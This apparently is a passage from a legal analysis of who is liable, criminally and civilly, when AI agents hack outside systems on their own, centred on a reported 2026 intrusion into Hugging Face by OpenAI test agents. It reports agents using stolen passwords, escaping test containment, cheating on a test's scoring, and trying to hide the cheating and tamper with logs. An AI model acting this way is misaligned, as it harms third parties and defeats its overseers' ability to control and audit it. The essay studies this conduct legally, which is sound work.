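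The model's developer is harder to hold liable, even though it trained the model that used the password and only it could correct that tendency for everyone who builds on the model. The rival would need to know which version was running, whether the developer had tested what the model did with passwords it found, and what the developer had told the startup about the results. A developer that had seen its model use stolen passwords in tests and said nothing would have a weak defence. Otherwise, it could argue that it sold a general-purpose model with many lawful uses, and that the startup chose to connect it to a browser and let it act on its own. AB 316 covers developers but removes only one of their arguments. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for developers.

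The tool provider probably faces the least legal risk. Its browser carried out the login, and its session records might prove exactly what the agent typed, but the provider never saw the task and could not tell a stolen password from one the user was entitled to use. The maker of an ordinary web browser isn't liable when someone uses it to break into an account. The rival would have a better case if the provider had helped agents pass as humans to get around websites' restrictions, or had ignored complaints about this startup. AB 316 might not apply to the provider if its browser contains no AI.

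More than one of them could be responsible, as in the Tesla case. The startup still looks like the rival's best target, because it had the most control over the agent and probably has the best records. It may be liable even if those records are gone. The rival might then never learn which subscriber had asked for its prices, but it could still show that the login came from the startup's agent.

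## Can anyone be prosecuted for what an agent did on its own?

Under current American law, probably no one can be prosecuted for what an agent did if nobody intended it or knew it was happening. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers almost everything OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, but prosecutors must also prove that a person had a guilty state of mind. No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI directed the break-in or knew of it at the time.

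### When a person uses an agent to hack

Someone who deliberately sets an agent on a victim is much easier to prosecute. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that an AI system steered the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords, but an attempt is also a crime under the CFAA.

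American law treats anyone who "willfully causes" a criminal act as if they had committed it personally, so it would not matter that a program typed the passwords. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* contrasts the OpenAI case with earlier ones of this kind, including a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and blamed on a group backed by the Chinese state. Those hackers' intent is obvious, but arresting them is difficult.

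The shop owner whose agent copied a rival's price list could be guilty of hacking if they told the agent to use the password it had found, but not if they only asked what the rival charged, because then they didn't intend the login. Learning about the login afterwards wouldn't make the owner guilty of hacking, though an owner who kept using the list knowing it was stolen might be charged with possessing a trade secret. That charge could also fail, because the law protects only secrets that a business takes reasonable steps to keep, and one of the rival's staff had left the password in a public file.

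### The elements of a hacking charge

Five offences in the CFAA could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face intrusion. The table summarises them from the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*.

| Offence | What must happen | Required state of mind | Longest prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking information | Unauthorised access that obtains information | Intentional access | 1 year, or 5 in some cases, such as when the information is worth over $5,000 |
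| Computer fraud | Unauthorised access that furthers a fraud and obtains something of value | Knowledge and intent to defraud | 5 years |
| Intentional damage | Sending a program or command that causes damage | Knowing transmission and intentional damage | 10 years |
| Reckless damage | Unauthorised access that causes damage | Intentional access and recklessness about the damage | 5 years |
| Damage and loss | Unauthorised access that causes damage and loss | Intentional access | 1 year |

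The longer prison terms for intentional and reckless damage apply only if the harm reaches a threshold, such as $5,000 of losses in a year. Intentional damage can bring a heavier sentence if somebody is hurt.

Prosecutors could prove most of what the middle column lists from OpenAI's report. The Act covers Hugging Face's servers. The agents accessed them without Hugging Face's authorisation, using stolen credentials, and took private data.

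Damage is a little harder to prove. The Act defines it as impairing the "integrity or availability" of data or a system, so copying a file isn't enough. But the agents also altered a private code repository and ran their own code on the servers. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to a break-in, and Hugging Face's repairs must have cost far more than $5,000.

The fraud charge is the weakest. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scoring of OpenAI's own test, so the most obvious victim was OpenAI, the company prosecutors would be charging.

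### Where the case breaks down

Every offence in the table requires some human intention. Nobody at OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion until a week after the access had ended.

Under section *9-48.000* of the Justice Department's manual, federal prosecutors may not charge someone with unauthorised access unless that person knew, at the time, the facts that made it unauthorised. Prosecutors can prove this from security barriers, warnings the defendant received, or what the defendant said and did. The department could rewrite its manual, but the intent requirement would remain because Congress put the word "intentionally" in the statute.

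OpenAI did tell its agents to hack a target program as part of the test. Criminal law sometimes transfers intent from the intended victim to the actual one, so a gunman who aims at one person and kills another is still guilty of murder. But OpenAI's chosen target was part of its own test, and attacking it was legal. OpenAI is closer to someone whose bullet leaves a shooting range. There is no criminal intent to transfer, so the remaining question is how carefully OpenAI ran the test.

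The offence of reckless damage still requires intentional access, because "recklessly" describes only the damage. It suits someone who breaks into a hospital's network out of curiosity and crashes it by accident. Prosecutors might show that OpenAI's staff recklessly risked an escape, but the CFAA does not make reckless access a crime. The one-year offence of damage and loss applies even if the defendant was not at fault for the harm, but it also requires intentional access.

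Michael Zweiback, who once led cybercrime prosecutions in Los Angeles, is more optimistic. He told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it can use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an escaped agent caused substantial damage, he said, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company.

The facts offer Zweiback some support. OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken over one of its internal services, and it resumed testing two days later. At the end of July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) questioned how rigorously the company secured and monitored its tests. But Zweiback did not name an offence that covers reckless access, and it is hard to find one. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023) notes that prosecutors have other statutes for computer crime. The most likely ones, such as wire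 fraud and trafficking in stolen passwords, require intent to defraud.

Zweiback's argument would be much stronger if somebody had died. State laws on involuntary manslaughter generally require only recklessness or gross negligence, and they don't depend on how the victim died. If an agent shut down a hospital's equipment and killed a patient, prosecutors could ignore the CFAA and ask whether the people running the agent had taken an outrageous risk. The gap in the law mainly concerns intrusions that injure nobody, like those in 2026.

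### Would the reports read like a confession?

The best case for treating the intrusion as a crime is Paul Ohm's suggestion to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports about it. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified at the September hearing that the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating and had tried to interfere with logs, according to Liu. Juries often treat such behaviour as a sign of guilt. An American company is also criminally liable for many crimes its employees commit on the job, even if it told them not to.

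However, the comparison requires prosecutors to describe the agents in two incompatible ways. To prove that OpenAI entered Hugging Face's servers, they would call the agents OpenAI's tools. To prove that it did so intentionally, they would have to treat the same agents as employees who can form intent. Courts accept the first description, but a tool has no intent that could be attributed to OpenAI. In a 2009 ruling about the tobacco company Philip Morris, an appeals court held that a company's liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary.

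Even if a court accepted the comparison between agents and employees, it would fit the Hugging Face case imperfectly. A company is usually liable for an employee's crime only if the employee was trying, at least in part, to benefit the company. The agents in the Hugging Face case were cheating on OpenAI's test, much like employees who falsify their own appraisals. The Medicare case fits better because that agent was looking for the figure OpenAI had asked for.

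Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of the companies intended the hacks. He also thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's own intention to them. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, would not consider a charge under the current CFAA. He told Johnson that amending it might not help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral.

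Raj's point is hard to answer under current law. Bailey's second point is less convincing, because Congress could make it a crime to recklessly allow any automated program to break into a computer. That law would cover a badly contained virus as well as an AI agent.

Ohm does not really disagree with the two former officials about current law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he saw a place for criminal law but warned that the need to prove intent could limit it. He urged Congress to consider strict liability when an agent causes death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. That rule would probably not cover the Hugging Face intrusion.

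### Do repeated incidents create knowledge?

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, argues that only the first company whose agents did this could say it hadn't known they were capable of it. After a second, third or fourth incident, he told Johnson, "we can't say that anymore".

It is unclear which incident came first. IAPS described the Hugging Face attack as the first known case in which an AI system chose a target and attacked it from start to finish against its developer's intentions. But Rep. Lieu's office points out that Anthropic's three incidents, which the company found only afterwards, date back as far as April. OpenAI's Medicare breach also happened before the Hugging Face attack and surfaced after it. Companies can't have learned from incidents that nobody had discovered, so Kajunju's argument applies mainly to intrusions since late July, when the disclosures began.

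Knowing that a result is possible is also different from knowing that it will happen, which in criminal law usually means being practically certain of it. A builder who puts up a hundred towers can predict that some workers will die, but the law does not treat the builder as having knowingly killed them.

Practical certainty is more plausible when a test involves many agents. Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000. Suppose each independently had a one in a thousand chance of breaking into an outside system. The chance that none would do so is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. A developer that knew those odds and ran the test anyway would have been practically certain that at least one agent would break in.

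But nobody has shown that OpenAI knew any such figure, and the agents were not independent, because they shared messages. A court might also decide that "intentionally" requires more than certainty. Kajunju's argument supports a finding of recklessness or negligence much better, which would help if Congress created an offence that required only one of those.

Unfortunately, his theory could also expose careful companies to more legal risk than their less careful competitors, because a company that searches its old logs for break-ins gains knowledge that prosecutors could later use against it.

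### What prosecutors are looking for

Federal policy focuses on people who use AI to commit crimes. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, an executive order told the Justice Department to prioritize AI-enabled hacking. According to Baker McKenzie, this includes using "AI agents to unlawfully access data or information" for a criminal or unlawful purpose. That description fits the attacker in Monterrey much better than OpenAI. The order also sets only priorities and can't remove an element from a crime.

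Kash Patel, the FBI director, said he focused on models built for crime because the bureau couldn't punish people who "created something lawfully" that a criminal then took and changed. That reasoning makes sense for stolen or modified models, but it doesn't cover OpenAI's agents, because no criminal took them.

The prosecutors' manual gives slightly more support for bringing a case. It tells prosecutors to consider whether a case would deter others, particularly in a "new or expanding area of criminal activity". It also tells them to decline cases about good-faith security research, but that exception would do little to help OpenAI. The company doesn't need it if it did not intend the access, and if prosecutors somehow proved intent, it would struggle to argue that copying Hugging Face's files was a way to make Hugging Face more secure.

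### Wilful blindness

Defendants can't always escape liability by avoiding the facts. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it, and the law then treats them as knowing it. The company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying.

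The Mondaq article describes an imaginary hospital that is short of money and uses an AI agent to bill the government. The hospital tells the agent to maximise receipts without breaking the law. After several months, the agent begins using false billing codes that increase the payments. Nobody at the hospital has knowingly committed fraud. But if a manager noticed the extra money, guessed the reason and cancelled an audit to avoid confirming it, a jury could find that the manager was wilfully blind.

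Prosecutors would need something like a message telling engineers not to check where the agents had gone, and the public record contains nothing like that about OpenAI. The on-call staff who let the test continue in June may have judged badly, but nothing suggests that they were avoiding the facts. Alabama's subpoena could still uncover such evidence if it exists.

Even then, wilful blindness substitutes for knowledge, but the CFAA requires intentional access, so a defendant could argue that wilful blindness is not enough.

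### Adding up what employees knew

Large companies divide information among many people, and some courts have allowed prosecutors to combine what different employees knew to show what the company knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals. A customer had repeatedly taken out more than $10,000 by cashing several smaller cheques at once. The trial judge had told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew.

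This approach would help to show that OpenAI understood the danger. Different staff dealt with the warning signs in May, June and July, and together they may have known more than any one of them did. But it wouldn't show that OpenAI knew about the break-in at Hugging Face while it was happening, because none of them did.

Courts are also more cautious about combining employees' intentions than about combining what they know. Facts can be combined fairly naturally, since one employee may know the customer's name and another the amount. It is much less clear how several employees with innocent intentions could give their company a guilty one, and the Philip Morris court was sceptical of that idea.

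### Charging the person in charge

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive can be convicted without proof that they knew about the violation. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, who had been fined $250 after rodents contaminated food in a Baltimore warehouse. Park hadn't handled the food, but he was guilty because he had the authority to prevent the problem and failed to do so after inspectors had already found rodents there.

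OpenAI's managers were in a somewhat similar position to Park, since they had the authority to stop the tests and had signs of trouble before the agents reached Hugging Face. But Park broke a food safety law that required no guilty state of mind. The CFAA requires one, so prosecutors can't simply apply the doctrine to hacking. The Mondaq article suggests that legislatures could extend the doctrine to AI agents.

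Criminal penalties for what an agent did on its own would have to be light, because American courts generally object to imprisoning people for acts they didn't commit, order or know about. But in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two executives whose egg company had sold eggs contaminated with salmonella.

### Australia's "corporate culture" rule

Australian law comes closer to covering a company whose staff never intended a crime. If a federal offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, the Criminal Code attributes that state of mind to a company that authorised or permitted the offence. Prosecutors can prove permission by showing that the company's culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance", or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. "Culture" includes policies, rules and ordinary practice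 in the relevant part of the company.

If Australia brings charges over the Medicare breach, prosecutors could ask how OpenAI supervised agents in training, whether staff ignored escapes, and what happened to people who wanted to slow down. They would not need an email from an executive ordering the break-in.

However, a separate provision requires the criminal act itself to come from the company's "employee, agent or officer". Parliament wrote this in 1995 and presumably meant a human or corporate agent. Prosecutors could respond that the employee who started the AI agent caused the access, and causing access is the only act that Australia's unauthorised access offence requires. This seems arguable, but no court has ruled on it.

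The evidence may also be weaker than in the Hugging Face case, because the Medicare breach happened on 19 June, before the alert and the takeover that make OpenAI's later decisions look bad. Australian prosecutors have rarely relied on corporate culture in any kind of case, so this would be a difficult one to start with.

### Failure to prevent a crime

The UK has created offences that punish companies for failing to take precautions against certain crimes. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to benefit it, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Since September 2025, large organisations have faced a similar offence for fraud, with a defence if they had reasonable procedures to prevent it. Prosecutors do not have to show that any director knew about the bribe or fraud.

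Neither offence covers hacking, and extending them to hacking would not make a company liable for what an AI agent did on its own. Both depend on a crime by an employee or another associated person. An AI agent is not a person in law, so it can't commit the underlying crime, and there would be no crime for the company to have failed to prevent.

Parliament or Congress could get around this by describing the act instead. A company might be guilty if it had not taken reasonable precautions and an agent it runs entered a computer without permission, where a human who did the same knowing the facts would be committing a crime. A trial of OpenAI would then concentrate on what it did between 5 and 7 July to stop another escape, which a jury could judge from emails, test settings and expert evidence.

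That looks like the most workable of these alternatives for a company that runs its own agents. But it would punish companies for carelessness, which criminal law usually avoids, and "reasonable precautions" would mean little until a regulator or court defined it. Limiting the penalty to a fine on the company would reduce the unfairness of punishing carelessness.

### A new American offence

US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to change the CFAA. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

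The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that, under the bill, a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable measures against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. Both state attorneys general and the federal government could prosecute. Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

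The developer offence would close most of the gap. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it could not deny knowing they could. The dispute would be about its safeguards, as under a British-style offence. The shop owner would probably be safe, because asking an agent for a rival's prices doesn't show the owner knew it would cause damage.

The most questionable part is "should have known", because it would make negligence punishable by prison. This also goes further than the plan Hawley had announced days earlier, which Roll Call described as covering "reckless design" and "reckless deployment". Nearly every leading model can now hack to some degree, so almost every major developer would meet the knowledge requirement. Recklessness would be a better standard for imprisoning people, while negligence is perhaps enough to fine a company.

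Criminal liability could also make companies less open. OpenAI's lawyers might have advised against publishing a report or showing outsiders the transcripts if a prosecutor could have used them to put an executive in prison. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring prompt reports and giving companies credit for honest ones, just as prosecutors gave Cruise credit for cooperating. Any new criminal law would apply only to future intrusions, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

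### Punishing the AI

Some legal scholars have considered punishing AI systems themselves. Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli law professor, argued in 2010 that an AI system could be criminally liable if it met the same requirements as a human offender. He suggested deleting a system as the equivalent of execution, and switching it off for a fixed period as the equivalent of imprisonment.

Convicting an AI agent is less strange than it sounds, because courts already convict corporations, which have no bodies or feelings either. In a 2019 article, the law professors Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch considered this comparison and accepted that convicting an AI might express public condemnation where no individual was to blame. But they concluded that more modest changes to human and corporate liability would be preferable.

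The CFAA's definition of a "person" lists individuals, corporations and government bodies, and ends with any "legal or other entity". A prosecutor might argue that an AI agent is an "other entity" and can therefore be prosecuted itself. But a court would almost certainly read that phrase in light of the rest of the list, which consists of people and organisations that can appear in court and pay a fine.

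It is also unclear what the court would be punishing. The hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of two models, and each stopped when its run ended. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also doing ordinary work for customers who were not involved in the attack, so deleting it would mostly have punished them. OpenAI did shut down the other model, but as a precaution.

Fining an agent makes little sense, since it owns nothing and the developer would end up paying. The threat of deletion might influence a model's behavior if its developer trained it to respond to such threats, but in that case the law could simply require the developer to train the model not to hack. Threats could also teach models to hide misconduct, which the agents in OpenAI's test were already trying to do.

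Another common objection is that nobody can tell what an AI system intended. The Mondaq article quotes a scholar who calls such intent "mostly opaque". This objection is weaker than it used to be because investigators can now read an agent's written reasoning, although that reasoning is imperfect evidence of intent.

A more practical worry is that putting the AI on trial would draw attention away from the people who built and ran it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that the story of machines going rogue distracted from the real problem. A guilty verdict against GPT-5.6 Sol would give that story legal backing, and Hugging Face would still have to pay for its own repairs.

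## Can civil suits and regulators succeed where prosecution fails?

Civil suits and regulators can sometimes succeed where prosecution fails, because a negligence claim does not require proof that anyone intended a break-in, and consumer protection law often doesn't either. But American accident law mainly compensates people for injuries and damaged property, and consumer law mainly protects buyers. Outside organisations mostly lost time and money in the 2026 intrusions, and both kinds of law cover those losses less well.

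### Suing OpenAI for negligence

Of the known victims, Hugging Face probably has the best case for negligence, but it would have to prove duty, breach, causation and loss.

A company whose activities might injure people or damage their property normally owes them a duty of reasonable care, but American courts are reluctant to extend that duty to protecting strangers from purely financial loss. In 2015 a gas storage field near Los Angeles began a leak that lasted almost four months. Thousands of residents moved out, and local businesses lost customers. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that businesses that had lost only income could not sue the gas company for negligence.

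Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI's agents damaged its property, because they altered a code repository and forced the company to rebuild parts of its system. Courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose. The shop owner's rival has a weaker claim, because the agent copied its price list but left the data intact. The rival might do better under trade secret law, which allows a civil suit against someone who had "reason to know" that a secret was obtained through improper means.

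To prove a breach of duty, Hugging Face would point to OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July. Causation would be harder to prove because the agents then escaped by a new route, so Hugging Face would have to name a precaution that would have stopped them. Postponing the tests or physically disconnecting the machines would have done so, but fixing a few more known weaknesses might not have.

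In most states a jury can also reduce the award if the claimant was partly at fault, and the rival's employee had left a password in a public file.

Hugging Face may find it simpler to sue for breach of contract, because OpenAI was one of its customers. It could do so if its terms of service forbid unauthorised access, as such terms usually do. A contract claim generally requires no proof of intent or carelessness, and the loss can be purely financial.

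### How exactly must a company foresee the harm?

OpenAI could argue that nobody would have predicted agents breaking into Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored. A claimant would reply that a developer should be liable for a foreseeable kind of harm even if it could not have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen.

British judges accepted a similar argument in 1963. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The boy won because burns were an obvious danger of leaving lamps where children could play with them, even though the explosion was a freak event. Similarly, if agents can reach the internet while practising hacking, there is an obvious danger that they will break into a stranger's computer, whichever one they choose.

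But almost anything becomes foreseeable if you describe it broadly enough. A year after the Edinburgh case, an English court considered a factory accident in which someone had knocked a lid into a vat of very hot liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but the lid reacted chemically and the liquid erupted a minute or two later, burning a worker, who lost his case. He would presumably have won if the court had described the danger simply as "burns from hot liquid".

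Agents have already caused quite different kinds of trouble, some of which would have been hard to predict from others. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofit groups filed in November, alleges that agents tried to hack a university's digital library, bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data, and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

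A sensible way to choose the description is to ask which dangers the missing precaution should have reduced. Cutting agents off from the internet would have prevented both an intrusion and a false report sent online, so a developer that failed to do so should be liable for either. If its only failure was not stopping agents from using passwords they found, it should be liable for the intrusion but not the report. American courts often reason in roughly this way, though juries have a lot of freedom in applying it.

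### The Hand formula

Foreseeing a danger does not oblige a company to prevent it at any cost. The best-known test of how much care is enough comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

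B < P × L

Suppose that isolating a test properly costs $3 million and would remove a 5% chance of a $100 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million, which is more than the cost of isolation, so the formula requires isolation. The developer has to count losses to other people as well as its own.

Earlier incidents matter because they change P. Suppose that before any incident, a developer thinks its test environment is 90% likely to be sound and 10% likely to be leaky. Each test carries a 1% risk of a serious break-in if the environment is sound and a 20% risk if it is leaky. The developer's overall estimate of the risk is then 2.9% per test, just too low to justify isolation.

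Then agents break out during a test. A breakout is much more likely in a leaky environment, so the developer should now estimate about a 69% chance that its environment is leaky. Its estimated chance of a breakout in the next test rises to about 14%, which makes isolation worth almost five times its cost.

| Situation | Chance of a break-in | Loss | Expected loss | Does the formula require isolation for $3 million? |
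|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 5% | $100 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Before any incident | 2.9% | $100 million | $2.9 million | No, narrowly |
| After one break-in | 14.1% | $100 million | $14.1 million | Yes |
| Smaller loss | 5% | $10 million | $0.5 million | No |

An incident at another company should raise the estimate less, because that company's environment may have had different flaws. Repairs should lower the estimate, and a jury would have to decide how much confidence the repairs OpenAI made before 7 July deserved.

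The last row is a problem for claimants. If the Hugging Face intrusion cost only a few million dollars, OpenAI might argue that expensive isolation was not worth it. But the loss in the formula should be an average over everything the agents might have done, including rare disasters such as shutting down a hospital, not just the loss from the actual intrusion.

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, as Hand later admitted. Judges usually just ask a jury what a reasonable person would have done. The formula still helps show that a developer needs a good explanation if it sees its agents escape and spends no more on containment.

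### Product liability

A claimant who can show that a product was defective may not need to prove carelessness, depending on the state and the type of defect. American law treats a product as defective if it differs from its intended design, has an unsafe design, or lacks an adequate warning. If an agent used stolen passwords, the defect would most likely be an unsafe design. To prove that, a claimant in many states must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer at an acceptable cost, which is close to the Hand formula.

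Courts have begun to treat some AI software as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, reasoning that the app was a product where her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The case settled before trial. The Tesla verdict concerned software inside a physical product, so it is less useful for predicting how courts will treat agents.

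Product liability fits the Hugging Face case badly. It applies to things a company sells or otherwise distributes, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the hacking. The shopping agent is a better fit because the startup sells it, but product liability, like negligence, generally does not cover a rival's lost sales.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

An older kind of strict liability would suit escaped agents better. In an English case decided in 1868, a mill owner's new reservoir burst into old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless, but he had to pay because he had brought something dangerous onto his land and it had escaped. American courts apply a similar rule to activities such as blasting with explosives, but only if the activity is uncommon and carries a highly significant risk of physical harm even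 when everyone is careful.

Testing AI agents for hacking ability is uncommon. But the intrusions at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal caused no physical harm, so a court would probably have to extend the rule or wait for a legislature to do it.

The main argument for extending strict liability to AI developers is that negligence liability encourages them to run each test carefully, but not to cancel tests whose expected harm exceeds their profit. Suppose a test would earn a developer $500,000 after expenses but, even with proper isolation, carries a 1% chance of causing others a $100 million loss, an expected loss of $1 million. Under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing if something goes wrong, so it runs the test. Under strict liability, it would cancel the test because it expects to pay $1 million in damages, twice what it would earn.

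Cancelling the test is the right result if nobody else benefits from it. But tests that reveal what a model can do also help the public. If this one would produce $2 million worth of safety information for other people, strict liability has prevented a useful test, because the developer bears all the risk but receives only part of the benefit. Strict liability therefore looks easier to justify for agents doing ordinary commercial tasks than for safety tests, though the best-documented intrusions of 2026 came from tests and training.

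### The EU's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so European claimants will not have to argue that software counts as one. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant material and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can make the same presumption if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely. A company cannot use a contract to escape its liability to an injured person.

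However, only individuals can claim. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not solely for professional use, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. If someone asked a defective agent to tidy their laptop and it destroyed their family photographs, they could claim. Hugging Face could not claim, because it is a company, and neither could the shop owner's rival, even if it were a European company.

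A second law might have helped businesses more. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had led to what an AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company in the rival's position therefore has to rely on its own country's law of fault.

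### When the defendant can't pay

Liability does little to deter a company that could never pay for the harm it might cause. If a startup with $10 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, the expected harm is $10 million. But the startup can lose only its assets, so its own expected cost is $100,000. It would therefore be worse off financially if it spent $1 million on a precaution that removed the danger, even though the precaution would prevent $10 million in expected harm.

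Insurance can help by letting a victim collect more than the company owns. An insurer can also insist on good controls and charge careless customers more. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there have been few claims over AI agents. They also rely on accidents being largely independent, whereas one flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, gave them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

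Anthropic warned in documents for its planned share sale that insurers might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund. The warning seems plausible, although companies have a reason to list every conceivable danger in such documents, since doing so protects them if investors later sue. The same problem would arise under a law that made developers strictly liable.

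Contracts can also move a loss to someone with less money and less control over the agent. Suppose the startup's terms limit its liability to a year's fees, and the shop owner pays $20 a month. If the rival wins damages from the owner, the owner can recover no more than $240 from the startup. The terms might also require the owner to reimburse the startup for any claim arising from the owner's use of the agent.

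These terms don't bind the rival, which never agreed to them and can still sue the startup directly. Courts also refuse to enforce some of them, for example when a company has committed fraud. But they are often valid between businesses, so a shop owner who had no say in how the agent worked may bear the loss.

### What the FTC could do

A regulator doesn't need a victim who is willing to sue. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving intent. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

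The FTC has used its power over unfair business practices to act against careless computer security. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole payment data from more than 619,000 customers. When the FTC sued, Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of what the law required. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2015 and said Wyndham had even less basis for it after the second attack. A developer whose agents have escaped before would face the same reasoning.

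But Wyndham's own customers lost their data because the company had protected it badly. In the Hugging Face case, the FTC would have to show that OpenAI's tests injured consumers who may never have dealt with OpenAI. The FTC's best examples of injured consumers would be the individuals whose private datasets the agents copied. OpenAI would reply that testing dangerous models benefits the public. The FTC would then have to show that OpenAI could have achieved the same benefits while isolating its tests better.

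Johnson reports that some experts want the FTC to treat agents' hacks as an unfair or deceptive practice, and to investigate and fine the developers on that basis. An investigation is realistic, but a first case would probably end in an order without a fine, as with Facebook in 2011. The order would also need to be specific. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required a "reasonable" security programme without defining the term.

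### Alabama's investigation

Many state consumer protection laws allow penalties for a first violation. California's attorney general, who is also investigating OpenAI, can seek up to $2,500 per violation. The total could be trivial or enormous, depending on whether a judge counts a careless test as one violation or counts one for each person it affected.

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced his subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August. His office is examining whether the company's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer laws (Priest, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*). A spokesperson had said OpenAI would give the authorities a technical report after its internal review (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity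 Test*).

On 16 September, two days after the subpoena's deadline, Marshall's chief counsel, Katherine Robertson, said that the state "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought". She was leading the investigation and running to succeed Marshall. Knowles (2026), in *Katherine Robertson*, reported that Alabama wanted to know what had happened and how OpenAI would fix it before deciding on further legal action. Alabama does not appear to have sued by early December.

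Deception will be hard to prove because nobody bought the research model. Alabama would have a better case if OpenAI had assured customers that it kept its tests contained when staff knew otherwise, and the subpoenaed documents might show whether it did. Consumer law fits a separate investigation, which several states opened in June, better. Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the investigation covers OpenAI's advertising, health data, and dealings with children and elderly people, all of which concern the company's own users.

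Robertson argued that state attorneys general have "a lot more agile" tools than Congress. That is true of opening an investigation, which needs no new law. But attorneys general are usually elected and may choose targets partly for political reasons. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that when Paxton, the Texas attorney general, sued the company in October, he was running for the US Senate with money from Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI. A politically convenient lawsuit can still be justified, but states are unlikely to pursue every developer equally.

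### A lawsuit to stop AI development

On 12 November, four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the suit as a way to prevent the spread of bioweapons and cyberattacks.

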